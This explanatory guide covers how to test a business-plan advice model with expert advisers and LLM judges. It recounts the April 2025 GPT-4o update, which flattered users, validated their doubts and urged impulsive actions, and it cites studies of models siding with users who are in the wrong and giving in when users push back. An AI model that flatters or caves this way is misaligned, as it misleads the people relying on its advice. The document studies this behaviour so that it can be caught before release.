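Every row is equivalent to at least 194 independent comparisons. Fewer than 20 advisers cannot reach the target, because k advisers can supply the equivalent of at most k/ρ independent comparisons, however many judgements they make. For three advisers, the limit is 30. Their judgements can still establish what those three prefer, but the developer wants to know what competent advisers in general would prefer.

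Reusing a prompt causes the same problem. Patwardhan and colleagues took three samples from each model for every task and had three people grade each sample. This gave 1,980 comparisons per model but covered only 220 tasks, so a model that happens to be good at one task gets credit for it in nine comparisons. For the main result, each comparison should use a different business plan.

### Reading disagreement among experts

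A 50 per cent win rate can mean that the two replies were equally good every time, or that the new model was clearly better on half the plans and clearly worse on the other half. To tell which, several advisers need to judge some of the same plans. If they agree on which reply is better for each plan, the models differ, and the developer should look for what the plans where the new model did worse have in common.

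If they disagree, she has to find out why. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, caused by inattention, mistakes or unclear guidelines, from signal, caused by real differences in belief and experience. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) adds that these sources of disagreement can interact. For example, an ambiguous text can lead different groups of readers to systematically different interpretations.

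Careless advisers tend to contradict themselves, so the developer can show each adviser one earlier pair again with the order reversed, and include a pair in which one reply accepts the £2.4 million. An adviser who fails both checks probably isn't reading closely. When the guidelines are unclear, advisers are consistent, but their reasons show that they are using different criteria. One may choose the reply that best protects the founder's savings, and another the reply that best answers her question. Clearer instructions should then raise agreement on new plans. If agreement stays low and the advisers find one another's reasons sensible, both replies are probably acceptable.

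Most disagreement in ordinary preference data seems to come from taste. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which annotators compared pairs of replies to open-ended requests, and disagreed about 39 and 24 per cent of the pairs. Length played a part in 38 and 44 per cent of the disagreements analysed, and factual or other errors in 14 and 24 per cent, though a disagreement could have several causes. Disagreements about business plans may come less from taste, because an adviser who misses a tenfold error is wrong whatever her taste.

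Random errors by judges also make a real difference look smaller. GDPval's experts agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time. If one reply was always better and the experts made independent mistakes, each would have had to pick the better reply about 82 per cent of the time to agree that often. With such judges, a new model that was really better on 65 per cent of plans would win only about 60 per cent of comparisons, and detecting the difference would take 194 independent comparisons. If the judges agreed only 60 per cent of the time, the model would win about 57 per cent, and detecting the difference would take some 430. Training judges for an hour may therefore save many hours of judging.

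### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had expert testers, automatic evaluations and trials with users, and still released a model that it withdrew within days. It published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, on 29 April 2025 and a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

OpenAI trains its ChatGPT models with SFT on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then with RL on several reward signals at once. The April update to GPT-4o combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also thought user feedback had probably made the sycophancy worse, because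 it can favour agreeable replies.

The first account gave a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account includes an experiment that removes the changes one at a time, so the contribution of the thumbs signal is unknown. Early training on ideal responses clearly did not prevent later rewards from making the model sycophantic. A developer who adds any RL after training on demonstrations therefore has to run the acceptance test on the final model.

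Before release, results generally looked good in offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts. Users also seemed to like the new version in A/B tests, which give it to some users and compare their reactions with those of others. OpenAI's release checks included no evaluation for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Its internal experts also talk to each new model, in what the company calls "vibe checks". None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, but some worried more about changes in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

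So the company had to weigh a few people's unease against favourable numbers. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

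OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline and A/B tests, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to give users more control over ChatGPT's personality. The two accounts came too early to show whether these commitments worked.

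A developer can prepare for the same conflict by deciding beforehand what expert testers can block. A comment that the model seems "slightly off" is hard to act on the day before a launch. If each tester must attach the reply that bothered her and write a sentence about it, other experts can judge similar replies blind to see whether they share her concern.

### Later evidence on sycophancy

The users who liked the April version were probably typical. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models from the generation of GPT-4o and Llama 3 affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time.

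In three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people, participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher than that of non-sycophantic ones. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a model. Those who used the sycophantic version became about 25 per cent more convinced that they were right and 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship than those who used the non-sycophantic version. Participants often described sycophantic models as "objective" or "honest". A founder who praises a reply for its honesty may therefore only be showing that she liked it.

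The experiments had no neutral condition, so they could only compare approval with disapproval. Participants may also have disliked being told they were wrong, but that doesn't mean they would prefer flattery to tactful criticism.

More recent models still have the problem. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations with a simulated user who pushed back over five messages. An LLM judge scored sycophancy separately from failure to acknowledge what the user had shared about feelings or circumstances. With an ordinary system prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26 to 64 per cent of the scenarios designed to test for it. In 94 per cent of the failures the judge cited, the sycophantic passage came after the first reply, so a test of single replies would have missed nearly all of them.

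Telling the models to put accuracy first greatly reduced sycophancy but often made them cold.

| Model | Sycophancy, ordinary prompt | Sycophancy, accuracy prompt | Poor acknowledgement, ordinary prompt | Poor acknowledgement, accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 7.4% | 5.5% | 41.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 15.5% |

A prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth avoided most of this problem in the four models that received it. It reduced Gemini's sycophancy to 24.9 per cent, and each of the four models acknowledged the user in at least 108 of 110 scenarios. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote the prompt with their own scoring rules in view, so the result may not carry over to other tests. They also cite work in which models trained on carefully filtered SFT data were still sycophantic, so it is worth testing for sycophancy even when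 every demonstration is candid.

### When users should judge and when experts should

Users are the right judges of whether a reply is clear, has a bearable tone and helped with what they wanted. But they can't reliably judge the things they came to the model for help assessing, such as whether the revenue figure is right.

Experts can also have tastes that users don't share, as in the author fine-tuning study. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) reviews similar conflicts and finds two main types of reader. One type, made up largely of lay people, valued readability and a varied vocabulary. For a product that writes birthday poems, those readers' opinions should count for more than a poet's.

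Where users' first reactions are unreliable, the developer can measure what they understood. After a founder reads the reply, the developer can ask her, without letting her look back at it, what first-year revenue will be and what she should do about the lease. A month later, the developer can ask what she did. If advisers prefer the new model but founders don't take in the bad news, the replies need clearer writing or more warmth. If founders prefer it and advisers don't, the developer is in the position OpenAI was in before the April release, and should hold the model back until the reason is known.

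### What automatic judges can still do

An LLM judge that is too easy to exploit as a reward can still be useful for testing, as long as nobody trains on its verdicts or uses them to filter data. For this reason, Pulipaka and colleagues ask developers to reserve FIGS for evaluation. A judge can compare every checkpoint overnight and pick out replies for advisers to read.

How far to trust an automatic rater depends on what it judges. The rubrics in *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, specify objective facts such as computed values and required fields. Its automatic rater agreed with human experts 96.2 per cent of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 99.8 per cent of the time. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used an LLM judge for overall comparisons of professional work. Positions were balanced, and the judge was not told which work came from a model. It agreed with human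 experts in 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72 per cent. With so few comparisons, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55 to 84 per cent.

The judge should come from a different model family than the model it tests, because a judge may prefer text like its own. This bias doesn't always appear. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 led the other two models in the check by 2.6 points with a judge from its own family, by 2.6 points with GPT-5.4 as judge, and by 5.3 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) averages the verdicts of judges from three families, which should reduce a preference that only one of them has, but not a weakness that all three share.

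The effect of reply length should be checked separately. Suppose the judge prefers the new model in 62 per cent of all comparisons, but in only 51 per cent of those where the replies' lengths differ by less than a tenth. Length then probably explains most of the preference, and advisers should say whether the longer replies are worth the extra reading.

Judges also tend to pick a winner even when people disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that this unfairly penalised models that asked for clarification when a request was ambiguous. In the business-plan grid, the right response to a plan with too little information is to ask for the missing figures, so a judge could mark down the new model for doing what the advisers taught it.

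Developers should measure the judge's agreement with experts again after every major change to the model, on replies that nobody used to adjust the judge's instructions. On a scale where one is perfect agreement and zero is chance, the FIGS judge's agreement with human labels on sycophancy was 0.75 on the validation set but 0.63 on a separate test set. If advisers and the judge disagree about which model is better, the advisers' verdict should stand.

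### The test for the business-plan model

The developer recruits 40 advisers and gives each of them 14 comparisons between the new model and the old one:

- six plans with a flaw of a kind that the demonstrations covered;
- three sound plans;
- three plans in situations that the demonstrations never covered, including some where the founder argues back, for example by claiming that her accountant has approved the figures;
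- two plans that another adviser has also judged, to measure agreement.

That makes 560 comparisons. At 15 minutes each, they take 140 hours and cost $15,540 at $111 an hour, about a twelfth of what the experts earned for the 675 demonstrations. The main result comes from the first nine plans on each adviser's list. These give 360 comparisons, which carry as much information as 200 independent ones, and the new model must win at least 205 of the 360 to show that it is better.

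The 120 sound plans and 120 unfamiliar ones each need a separate result, and a reasonable minimum is that the new model wins at least half of each. A model with a true win rate of 60 per cent on both sets would fail at least one check only about 2 per cent of the time. The checks are lenient, though, because a model with a true win rate of 45 per cent on one set would still pass that check about one time in six.

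Advisers also mark any reply that could seriously harm the founder, whichever reply they prefer. Advice to sign an unaffordable lease should block release even if the model wins 300 comparisons. If advisers find no such reply among the 120 unfamiliar plans, the true rate could still be about 2.5 per cent.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| At least 205 wins in 360, at least half in both separate checks, no seriously harmful reply, and founders understand the advice | Release |
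| The model wins on flawed plans but invents errors in sound ones | Revise the data, with more sound plans and matched pairs |
| Advisers' reasons show that they read the guidelines in two ways | Clarify the guidelines, correct the affected demonstrations, and train again |
| Advisers prefer the new model, but founders find it cold or miss the main point | Revise the data for tone and clarity, keeping the advice itself |
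| The model gives in when the founder argues back | Add demonstrations of longer conversations, and check any later RL for rewards that favour agreement |
| The model gets totals wrong | Change the method, using a verifier or a calculator |
| Totals are right, but the model still reports the wrong flaw after a revision of the data | Change the method, using advisers' written criticism of its replies |

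A result of 190 wins in 360 fits none of these rows. It is consistent with both no improvement and a true win rate of almost 60 per cent. The advisers' reasons may show what to improve. The developer shouldn't add comparisons one at a time until the total looks good, because that raises the risk of a false pass.

Testing several candidates also raises the risk. If five models are exactly as good as the old one, the chance that at least one appears better is about 12 per cent, assuming separate tests. The developer should therefore use a small trial to choose one candidate and give only that one the full test. If it fails and she revises the demonstrations after reading the advisers' reasons, the next version should be tested on new plans, because she now knows what was in the old ones.
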